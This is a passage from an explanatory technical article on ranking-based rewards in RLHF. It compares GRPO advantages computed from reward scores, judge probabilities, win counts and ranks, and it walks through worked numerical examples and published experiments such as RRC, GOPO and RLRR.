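# Ranking-Based Rewards in RLHF: Comparing a Model's Samples with Fixed Anchors or with One Another

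## How a reward model's judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A training algorithm adjusts the language model to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. Developers use RLHF for conversation, advice, writing and other open-ended work in which no program can check an answer.

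Many recent reward models compare two responses and pick the better one, rather than scoring each response on its own. Ranking-based rewards use these judgements in reinforcement learning by giving each response credit for the comparisons it wins. The designer has to choose whether to compare each response with anchors, which are responses that stay fixed while the language model changes, or with other responses that the language model has just produced for the same prompt. Both schemes use the same training process, and most of the arguments for one over the other depend on how that process works.

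### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from comparisons because labellers often find it hard to give a response a numerical score. In the standard pipeline described in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples, then sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which they prefer. Each record in this preference data holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but no rating of how good either response is.

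The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the missing numbers. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

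Suppose four responses to the prompt "Explain how a vaccine works" have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A labeller would prefer the first to the second 73% of the time, to the third 88% of the time and to the fourth 95% of the time. If two responses had equal scores, the labeller would prefer each one half the time.

Developers fit such scores to real choices by training the reward model to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If the labeller preferred a response with score 2 to one with score 1, the loss is 0.31. If they preferred the response with score 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

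This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to all four vaccine scores would leave every predicted probability, and so the loss, unchanged. Wu and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions have identical Bradley–Terry losses on any preference data if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The data can therefore determine only how much better one response is than another to the same prompt. A sonnet that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a vaccine explanation that scores 2. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, lists this poor calibration across prompts among the causes of unstable training, because a learning algorithm may treat a response as good when its high score reflects only the prompt.

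### From scores to updates

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. One response sampled from it is a rollout. Training aims to raise the average reward of the policy's rollouts, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

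The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes rollout $y$ more likely. The reward determines how far the parameters move in that direction.

This formula gives noisy gradient estimates. With vaccine scores of 102, 101, 100 and 99, every rollout gets a strong push upwards, and the small differences that matter emerge only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward reduces the variance without changing the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one and a constant push on all of them cancels out. The difference $r - b$ is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout did than the baseline. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

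A popular baseline is the policy's own average reward on the prompt. Wu and colleagues show that the policy gradient with this baseline equals an average over pairs of rollouts, with each pair weighted by the difference $r(y_1)-r(y_2)$. Reinforcement learning with scores therefore already compares the policy's samples with one another.

The algorithms differ in how they estimate the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default in RLHF, trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward. It also clips each update to keep the policy from moving too far in one step. The critic has to learn the arbitrary offset that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves in each prompt's scores. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can therefore make different updates from two reward models that encode the same preferences.

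Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its DeepSeekMath paper, needs no critic. It samples a group of $m$ rollouts for the same prompt and measures each reward against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. The four vaccine scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 100 to every score leaves these advantages unchanged, so the offset that preference data cannot determine has no effect on GRPO.

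Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged, so tiny differences in score can count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and −1, although the first four are nearly equal. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts whose rewards vary little. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but this reduces the weight of prompts on which nearly all rollouts fail and a few succeed, and those may be valuable to learn from. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. The version in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is then zero and the prompt contributes no preference signal.

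RLHF usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The training objective subtracts $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference policy's. Without this penalty, the policy can start to produce nonsense that exploits errors in the reward model. DeepSeek's original version of GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations now set $\beta$ to zero. In ranking-based rewards, developers can also sample anchors from the reference policy.

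### Reward models that score and reward models that judge

The reward model described so far is discriminative. Its builders replace a language model's next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Although the training data come in pairs, the model scores one response at a time. It is fast, and it gives each response the single score that the policy gradient requires.

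A generative reward model, or judge, is still a language model. It takes an instruction, the prompt and two responses labelled A and B as input, and writes "A" or "B". Developers train it as they would any language model, by raising the probability of the correct label. Many judges write an analysis of the two responses before giving a label. According to *CAMEL* (2026), discriminative models are efficient and stable but hard to interpret, while a judge's reasoning can be inspected but takes more compute with every token it writes.

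Judges are more accurate than discriminative models on unfamiliar material. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 400,000 comparisons. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the discriminative model picked the preferred response 69.3% of the time and the judge 66.8%. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models whose data come from other sources, the judge led by 80.0% to 74.1%. The researchers argue that the Bradley–Terry loss gives a capable language model such a strong signal that it overfits, whereas the harder task of reading an instruction and two responses in one sequence forces it to generalise. RewardBench more closely matches reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing responses unlike those the labellers saw.

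Written reasoning can also catch errors that a score alone misses. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a word problem about streaming subscriptions that cost $10 "each". A discriminative model trained to recognise correct answers gave 0.999 out of 1 to a solution that did not account for the word "each". A generative model that worked through the solution step by step found the mistake and gave the solution 0.0015.

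Not every language model is better at comparing responses than at scoring them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested off-the-shelf models in both roles. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was more accurate when it chose between two responses (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%). Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate at scoring (79.3%) than at choosing (74.2%), using the better prompt for each method. Comparing two long texts in one reading seems to require a stronger model, or one trained for the task.

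### A probability in place of a score

GRPO's update rule requires a number for each of the four vaccine rollouts, but a pairwise judge only compares two of them at a time.

The usual fix is to use the probability that the judge assigns to a verdict as the reward. This probability is available because a language model assigns one to every possible token before it writes the next. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with a model that judged whether a single solution was correct, using the probability of "Yes" as the solution's score. With a pairwise judge, each rollout also needs an opponent. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues use the policy's greedy response as the opponent, produced by choosing the most probable token at every step. The procedure for a rollout $o$ is as follows.

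1. The current policy generates its greedy response $o_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the prompt.
2. The judge reads the prompt with $o$ as response A and $o_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as response B, and the training program records the probability of "A".
3. The judge reads the pair again in the opposite order, and the program records the probability of "B".
4. The average of the two probabilities is the reward.

The second reading offsets position bias, judges' tendency to favour a response because of its place in the input. If the judge gives the rollout a 0.84 chance of winning when it comes first and 0.76 when it comes second, the reward is the average, 0.80. Other systems use a different opponent, such as the ground-truth answer that Xu and colleagues take from the dataset. Unlike that answer, the greedy response changes whenever the policy does, so it is not an anchor.

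This works well with a well-calibrated judge. If the greedy response has a Bradley–Terry score of 0.5, the four vaccine rollouts beat it with probabilities of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.32, +0.51, −0.51 and −1.32, almost the same as those from the hidden scores. The fix's weakness must therefore come from how real judges differ from this ideal.

### Why the probability makes a weak reward

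The most direct criticism comes from *RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction), a later paper by largely the same group that built GRAM. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminative model and a reasoning judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge did clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which ask for the better of two responses. They then used each model as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, and tested the policy on AlpacaEval2, where an evaluator model compares its responses to 805 user requests with GPT-4's. The policy's win rate rose from 27.4% to 30.5% with the discriminative model and to 31.4% with the judge's probabilities. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 33.2% and 35.8%.

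The smaller gap is within sampling error, which is about 1.6 points for a win rate near 31% on 805 requests. The larger one is harder to dismiss. The judge also had some advantage in the ranking test because it had learned from the written rationales in the training data as well as the labels, while the discriminative model had only the labels. The RRC paper cites the GRAM results as earlier evidence of the same pattern, but they are more favourable to probability rewards than that citation suggests. In the GRAM experiments, PPO raised a policy's win rate from 4.6% to 5.3% with a regularised discriminative model, to 6.8% with an ordinary judge and to 12.6% with GRAM itself, a judge with extra training on unlabelled responses. *GRAM-R²* (2025) also reports steady improvement under PPO with a judge that reasons before its verdict. Probability rewards can therefore train policies, and the narrower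 finding that a judge's lead in ranking mostly fails to carry over to the trained policy rests mainly on the RRC experiments.

Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for the loss in the RRC paper. One is that probabilities collapse towards 0 or 1 when the judge reasons first. After writing several paragraphs explaining why response A is better, the judge is almost certain to answer "A", even if the other response was nearly as good. In their measurements, 42.3% of probabilities fell in the lowest tenth of the range and 46.0% in the highest tenth, leaving 11.7% in between. Those figures come from a pointwise judge, which reads a single response and writes a quality label, not from the pairwise judge used for the rewards.

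Written reasoning also narrows the verdict distributions of pairwise judges, but by very different amounts. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread of these distributions on RewardBench with and without reasoning. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, so the smaller model kept most of its uncertainty.

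In the vaccine example, extreme probabilities can harm GRPO in two ways. If reasoning drives the four probabilities to 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the best rollout earns no more than the second best. If all four rollouts beat the greedy response, with probabilities of 0.995, 0.990, 0.985 and 0.980, the differences may be pure noise, yet dividing by the standard deviation expands them to advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

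Xu and colleagues consider it a benefit that probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. They argue that once a rollout easily beats its opponent, the learning signal shrinks, so the policy has less incentive to chase ever higher rewards on prompts it has already mastered. This holds for PPO, which they use, but not for GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the size of the signal.

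The RRC experiments tried two simple remedies for collapse, and neither gave a consistent improvement, which suggests that collapse is not the only problem. The first was to have the judge give its verdict without reasoning. This changed the AlpacaEval2 result from 31.4% to 32.4% with the smaller judge and from 35.8% to 35.1% with the larger. It probably helped so little because the judge's probabilities become more spread out but its verdicts become less accurate. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench when it chose between responses without reasoning. The second remedy was to sample several lines of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues did with 32 samples per solution. Averaging can restore intermediate values, because a close contest will produce some confident verdicts for each side. In the RRC experiments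 it gave 30.1%, below the 31.4% from a single line of reasoning.

The second reason probably matters too. A verdict's probability expresses how confident the judge is, which is different from how much better one response is than the other. A judge can be certain that one response is only slightly better, and it can also be certain without good grounds. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, describes a panel of language models that fact-checked the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but qualified that refutation for patients with lung disease who wore N-95 masks for long periods. The panel returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96, even though it could have chosen a label for conflicting evidence.

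The probabilities are still useful. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, and in 92 of them, decisions based on the full distribution were more accurate than decisions based on the most likely verdict. A method that keeps only the verdict therefore loses some information. The assumption behind ranking-based rewards is that several plain verdicts against different opponents are more useful than one finely graded probability against a single opponent. In the RRC experiments, rewards built from counts of wins did train better policies.

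## Turning an order into an advantage

A pairwise judge can put rollouts in order, but GRPO needs a number for each one. In the RRC paper, Wang and colleagues ask two things of that number. *Order preservation* means that a preferable response always earns more: if $o_i \succ o_j$, then $r(x,o_i) > r(x,o_j)$. *Margin awareness* means that the gap between two rewards is proportional to the gap in quality:

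$$r(x,o_i) - r(x,o_j) \propto q(x,o_i) - q(x,o_j)$$

Here $q$ is a response's true quality, which nobody observes directly.

Ranking the rollouts correctly matters because GRPO makes a rollout more likely only if its reward is above the group's mean. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, argues that any inversion in the ranking therefore gives the policy a misleading signal. The harm depends on which rollouts are swapped. The four vaccine explanations had advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If a judge swapped the best two, training would still make both more likely, but it would reinforce the second-best more strongly than the best. If it swapped the middle two, training would make the second-best explanation less likely and the third-best more likely.

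Margin awareness matters because the advantage also sets the size of the update. When one explanation is excellent and the other three are equally dull, the excellent one should get nearly all the credit, and accidental differences among the others should have little effect.

### Rewards from wins and ranks

The RRC reward is a count of wins. When the $m$ rollouts in a group compete with one another, it is

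$$r_i=\alpha W_i$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of other rollouts in the group that rollout $i$ beats or, with anchors, the number of anchors it beats. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments.

Another option is to start from each rollout's rank $\rho_i$, where 1 is best, and space the values evenly from 1 down to −1:

$$v_i = 1-\frac{2(\rho_i-1)}{m-1}$$

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, describe this mapping as an alternative to standardised Elo ratings for training a model to write jokes. They used Elo ratings, which are scores fitted to wins and losses, to rank 24 candidate jokes for each prompt. The median joke had a standardised rating of −0.48 because a few jokes were far ahead of the rest. The rank mapping moves the median to 0 and removes the skew, but it also discards information about how far ahead the best jokes were.

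If the verdicts order the rollouts without ties or contradictions, a rollout's win count is $m-\rho_i$. Win counts and mapped ranks then differ only in offset and scale, and GRPO's normalization removes both differences.

### What GRPO's normalisation cancels

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward in a group by a positive number $a$ and then adds $c$. The group's mean changes from $\mu$ to $a\mu+c$ and its standard deviation from $s$ to $as$. The new advantage is

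$$A_i'=\frac{(ar_i+c)-(a\mu+c)}{as}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}=A_i$$

For eight rollouts in a strict order, the win counts have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.29, which give the following advantage values.

| Rank | Wins | Reward at $\alpha=0.1$ | Rank mapped to [−1, 1] | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.71 | +1.09 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | +0.65 |
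| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.14 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.71 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.00 | −1.53 |

Every strictly ordered group of eight gets these same advantages, whether the rollouts range from a clear, accurate explanation to gibberish or are eight paraphrases with trivial differences.

GRPO with scores also has part of this problem, since it ignores how widely a group's scores are spread, but it preserves their relative spacing. If one rollout scored 5 and the other seven scored almost exactly 0, GRPO with scores would give the top rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each. With ranks, the top rollout would get only +1.53, and the others would get advantages ranging from +1.09 to −1.53 despite their nearly equal scores.

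The normalisation also cancels $\alpha$, as long as the ranking-based reward is the only reward. In the RRC experiments where the policy reasoned before answering, the total reward also included 1 for a response with the required tags around its reasoning and its answer, and 0 for any other response. $\alpha$ then determines how much a win counts relative to correct formatting. In a group of eight rollouts, each can have at most seven wins, which add 0.7 at $\alpha=0.1$, so any correctly formatted rollout earns more than any badly formatted one. Correct formatting counts as much as one win at $\alpha=1$ and a tenth of a win at $\alpha=10$. If the best of the eight rollouts lacks the tags and the other seven have them, its advantage is −1.93 at $\alpha=0.1$ and +1.50 at $\alpha=10$.

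This exchange rate probably explains why performance in the RRC paper depended on $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 10 and found that performance was fairly stable between 0.05 and 0.5 but declined gradually above 1. The decline is probably because the format reward can no longer outweigh a single win above $\alpha=1$, so the policy has little incentive to learn the format. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that large factors amplify noise and make the normalisation unstable, but the normalisation cancels a factor of 10 as exactly as a factor of 0.1. The format-reward explanation assumes that the ablation included the format reward. It also implies that $\alpha$ should stop mattering once every rollout has the right format, because the format reward is then the same for the whole group and cancels out.

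Other experiments confirm that the relative weight of two rewards can matter under GRPO. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a weighted sum of a final-answer check and a score from a process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 36.0% when the answer check had a weight of 0.2, 37.5% at 0.5 and 39.5% at 0.8.

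### Whether win counts carry margins

Wang and colleagues claim that win counts meet both of their requirements. Order preservation follows directly if the judge is right. For margin awareness, they argue that a substantially better response beats more competitors, while responses of similar quality have similar win counts.

With a judge that never errs, the argument fails. Each rollout beats exactly those ranked below it, so the difference between two rewards is

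$$r_i-r_j=\alpha(\rho_j-\rho_i)$$

Two rollouts next to each other in the ranking always differ by one win, however large the gap in quality between them. The difference between any two rollouts' win counts depends only on how many others rank between them.

Averaged over many groups, the claim is partly true. A rollout's share of wins estimates the proportion of the policy's responses that it beats, and more responses usually fall within a wide quality gap than a narrow one. But the share of wins is far from proportional to quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a response one standard deviation above average beats 84% of the policy's responses, compared with 50% for an average one. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three raises the share only from 97.7% to 99.9%, so exceptional responses score little higher than very good ones.

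Proper margins appear when verdicts are probabilistic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rollout $i$ beats rollout $j$ with probability $\sigma(q_i-q_j)$, so its expected number of wins is

$$\mathbb{E}[W_i]=\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(q_i-q_j)$$

For small gaps, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$. Substituting this and writing $\bar q$ for the group's mean quality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W_i]\approx\frac{m-1}{2}+\frac m4\,(q_i-\bar q)$$

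A response's expected number of wins is then its quality times one constant plus another. GRPO cancels both constants, so expected win counts yield nearly the same advantages as the hidden qualities would. A clearly better response gets a larger advantage because it wins more reliably.

Four rollouts with qualities of 2, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 show the difference between the two kinds of judge.

| Quality | Advantage from true quality | Expected wins with a Bradley–Terry judge | Advantage from expected wins | Advantage with an error-free judge |
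| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +1.71 | 2.64 | +1.70 | +1.34 |
| 0.2 | −0.34 | 1.29 | −0.31 | +0.45 |
| 0 | −0.57 | 1.12 | −0.57 | −0.45 |
| −0.2 | −0.80 | 0.95 | −0.82 | −1.34 |

The error-free judge produces worse advantages than the fallible one. It gives the second rollout a positive advantage for being slightly better than two mediocre ones, even though the second rollout is well below the group's average quality. The fallible judge avoids this because it often picks the slightly worse rollout in close comparisons.

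Researchers can also use the same relationship to calculate margins from win rates. A response that beats another 73% of the time is ahead by one Bradley–Terry point. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a similar conversion for whole models, with one point of reward-model score equal to about 174 Elo points. The method is less precise when the gap is large. A lead of 5 points gives a win rate of 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives almost 100%, so it would take hundreds of comparisons to distinguish them.

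Margins reach the policy only if two conditions hold. First, verdicts must be averaged over repeated judgments or many groups, because a single round gives whole numbers of wins, which are a noisy sample of the expected counts. Second, the judge's verdicts must vary more when the responses are closer in quality. If the judge always reaches the same verdict on a trivial difference, its verdicts provide no margin. Reasoning can cause this, and it almost eliminated the spread in GPT-4o's verdict distributions. Verdicts that vary for another reason, such as the order of the responses, produce a false margin.

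Methods that make verdicts more reliable can also remove margins. In RRC's voting variant, the judge compares each pair several times and the majority decides. With nine votes, a response that wins 60% of single comparisons wins the majority vote 73% of the time, and one that wins 75% of single comparisons wins it 95% of the time. The published algorithm for all-pairs ranking removes margins entirely by sorting the rollouts into a single order and giving each one $\alpha$ for every rollout below it. A group of eight therefore always receives rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and so on down to 0, however close the votes were. If the experiments followed this algorithm, margins within the group cannot explain why all-pairs ranking trained better policies than the judge's probabilities did.

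A designer who wants the reward to reflect the margin of each win can count individual votes instead of majority decisions, or use graded comparisons. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward in the simplest case is a rollout's average preference score against the rest of its group, which then goes through GRPO's usual normalisation. A narrow win adds less to this average than a decisive one. The approach depends on the quality of the graded scores. A reasoning judge's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so using them would produce rewards close to win counts.

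### What score sizes contribute

Researchers can test how much the sizes of a discriminative reward model's scores matter by training one policy on the scores and another on only their order. This test isn't possible with a pairwise judge, which outputs only a preference between two samples.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, made this comparison. They argue that a reward model trained on pairwise preferences is more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, sorts the rollouts by score and replaces GRPO's advantage with one that falls evenly from +2 to −2:

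$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{m-1}$$

The GOPO experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on summarisation, chat and instruction following with eight rollouts per prompt. GPT-5 then compared summaries and chat responses from GOPO and GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52–61% of the comparisons on summarisation and 46–59% on chat, depending on the checkpoint and the sampling temperature. For the smaller models, it won 49–58% at the end of training. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

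The speed-up may come as much from larger updates as from ranks. For eight rollouts, GOPO's advantages are ±0.29, ±0.86, ±1.43 and ±2.00, or 1.31 times the values in the eight-rollout table. Choi and colleagues calculate that the mean squared advantage is $4(m+1)/(3(m-1))$, which is 1.71 for a group of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. They link this to their finding that GOPO policies move away from the reference policy faster. Multiplying all advantages by 1.31 has an effect similar to raising the learning rate or weakening the KL penalty. Running GRPO with its advantages enlarged by the same factor would separate the two explanations, but the published comparison does not include such a run.

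Pronesti and colleagues tested GOPO independently and found a smaller benefit. When they trained on mathematics with the scores of one process reward model, average accuracy was 36.4% with GRPO and 37.1% with GOPO, from a single training run of each. When the reward was a simple check of the answer, GOPO did worse than GRPO, with 36.0% against 37.4%. Ties are a probable reason, because GOPO assigns a different rank to every rollout, so two equally correct solutions get different advantages. Their own method, G3PO, gives tied rollouts the average of their ranks.

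Ranks prevent extreme advantages. GOPO's largest advantage is 2 for any group size, while under GRPO a lone outlier can get +2.65 in a group of eight and +7.94 in a group of 64. Pronesti and colleagues point out that this limit does not make the updates less noisy on average. They measured the gradient norm, which reflects the size of an update, for GRPO and for G3PO, which ranks solutions by correctness and then by process score. G3PO's median norm was higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.22 for GRPO. But G3PO's norm never exceeded twice its median, while GRPO's did so on 7% of steps and peaked at almost five times its median.

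*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests ranks more cleanly. In its framework, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), the reward for open-ended tasks falls evenly from 1 for the best rollout to 0 for the worst. GRPO then normalises these rewards, so, unlike in GOPO, ranks do not enlarge the advantages overall. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write, using two existing reward models, and tested it on WritingBench, where a critic model grades the texts. Replacing scores with ranks raised the result from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. These small gains suggest that the sizes of the scores were not helping.

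A third RLRR policy reached 81.33 with a new reward model that reads four responses together and outputs their order. That model also had its own training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from comparing responses.

Niu and colleagues explain the benefit of ranks partly by their bounded variance. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, while a reward model's scores have no limit. The bound cannot fully explain the benefit under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 in either case. Their point about outliers is stronger. One extreme score shifts the group's mean and squeezes the other advantages together, as in the group with one advantage of +2.65 and seven of −0.38. Ranks limit the damage if the extreme score is a mistake, but they discard the most useful information in the group if it is correct.

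For mathematics, RLRR adds a small bonus for rank to a correctness reward of 0 or 1:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{correct}}+\tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{\rho_i}-1\right),\qquad \tau=0.1$$

The bonus never exceeds 0.1, but it can still have a large effect on the advantage because the normalisation is scale-invariant. If all eight solutions are correct, the correctness reward cancels and the normalisation scales up the differences between their bonuses. The lowest-ranked solution would then get an advantage of −1.58 despite being correct. RLRR prevents this by keeping the advantage of a correct solution at or above −0.001 and that of an incorrect one at or below +0.001.

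With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 65.9% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for GRPO. The quality of the ranking may not explain most of such gains. In an ablation with a smaller policy and four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and RLRR 38.0%. A version of RLRR that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones but otherwise ordered them at random averaged 37.5%. RLRR's advantage over GRPO also disappeared when the group size rose from 8 to 16, with both methods averaging 55.4%. Larger groups more often contain both correct and incorrect solutions, so GRPO wastes fewer groups. Much of RLRR's benefit in mathematics therefore seems to come from extracting some signal from groups whose solutions are all correct or all wrong.

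Ranking is not the only response to unreliable score sizes. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, keep the sizes but give uncertain ones less weight. They represent each rollout's reward as an interval with midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$. To set the widths, they compare judge-based scores with known rewards on a small labelled dataset, aiming for intervals that contain the true reward at least 90% of the time. The advantage adds up the differences between midpoints:

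$$A_i=\frac1m\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly a comparison loses weight as the intervals widen. If every interval shrinks to a point, the formula becomes $r_i-\mu$, which is the advantage in Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

Weighting each pair separately can change the sign of an advantage. Lee and colleagues give the example of a group from training with one incorrect response and seven correct ones. Six of the correct responses had an interval of 0.71 to 1, and the seventh had a wider one, from 0.48 to 1. The seventh response's midpoint was just below the group's mean, so Dr. GRPO gave it a negative advantage, about −0.002, while Range-GRPO gave it a positive one, about +0.003. The change was tiny compared with the incorrect response's advantage, which was about −0.68 under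 Dr. GRPO.

The main controlled test was a toy task in which GPT-2-small had to pick the best of several candidates. Range-GRPO averaged 39.4% accuracy over three runs. The best method that reduced each interval to a single number averaged 31.8%, but with a standard deviation of 14 points across runs, so Range-GRPO's lead is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabelled questions from other subjects. It averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on other benchmarks, compared with 40.6% and 52.9% for the best competing method. The competing methods got their rewards in different ways, and none used ranks alone, so these results show that the whole system works, but not whether weighted sizes are better than ranks.

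## Ranking a policy's samples against one another

Self-comparison ranks each rollout against other responses that the current policy produced for the same prompt. The training program can compare every pair of rollouts, compare one rollout with all the others, or run a knockout tournament. These schemes can assign quite different advantages to the same rollouts.

### Updating on two samples

An early method of this kind still relied on scores. In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy on the difference between their rewards. At the start of an update, the gradient for one pair is

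$$\tfrac12\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

P3O pushes the policy toward the better response and away from the worse one with equal weight. Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels any offset shared by the prompt's scores, so P3O doesn't need a critic to learn that offset.

P3O also preserves the margin between two scores. Two vaccine explanations with scores of 2 and 1 get pushes of +0.5 and −0.5, while explanations with scores of 2 and −1 get +1.5 and −1.5. GRPO with a group of two would give +1 and −1 in both cases, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

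Like PPO, P3O clips its updates. One version limits the change in each response's probability separately, and the other limits the change in the ratio between the two probabilities. Wu and colleagues trained policies with up to 6 billion parameters to summarise forum posts and answer questions. On question answering, GPT-4 chose the answer from the ratio-clipping version of P3O over PPO's 57.0% of the time.

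The reward model in P3O is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that scores the two responses separately, and only the update is pairwise.

Pairwise-RL, which Xu and colleagues at ByteDance published in April 2025, uses a pairwise reward model to compare each rollout with the ground-truth answer from the dataset. PPO trains the policy to raise the predicted probability that the rollout is the better response. The method never compares two rollouts for the same prompt, so despite its name it is an anchor method, with one anchor per prompt.

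### Comparing every pair

Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether P3O could be extended to more than two ranked responses. All-pairs ranking amounts to such an extension, but it uses a judge's verdicts instead of reward differences. Wang and colleagues call their version self-competitive ranking (SCR).

1. The policy generates $m$ rollouts for a prompt. The main experiments use eight.
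2. The program forms every possible pair and randomly decides which response the judge will see as A and which as B.
3. The judge picks the better response in each pair. In the voting version, it judges each pair eight times and the majority decides.
4. The program combines the verdicts into one order, resolving any cycles.
5. Each rollout earns $\alpha$ for every rollout below it.

Random labels keep position bias from favouring any rollout on average, but a rollout's label can still decide whether it wins a close comparison.

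*ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, describes the same scheme as a round-robin tournament. Its judge scores both rollouts in a pair, and the one with the higher score wins. A rollout's reward is its share of wins, $W_i/(m-1)$. This differs from a win count only by a constant factor, which GRPO cancels.

If the judge always names a winner, each comparison adds exactly one win to the group. The $m$ rollouts therefore share $m(m-1)/2$ wins, and the average is always

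$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m W_i=\frac{m-1}{2}$$

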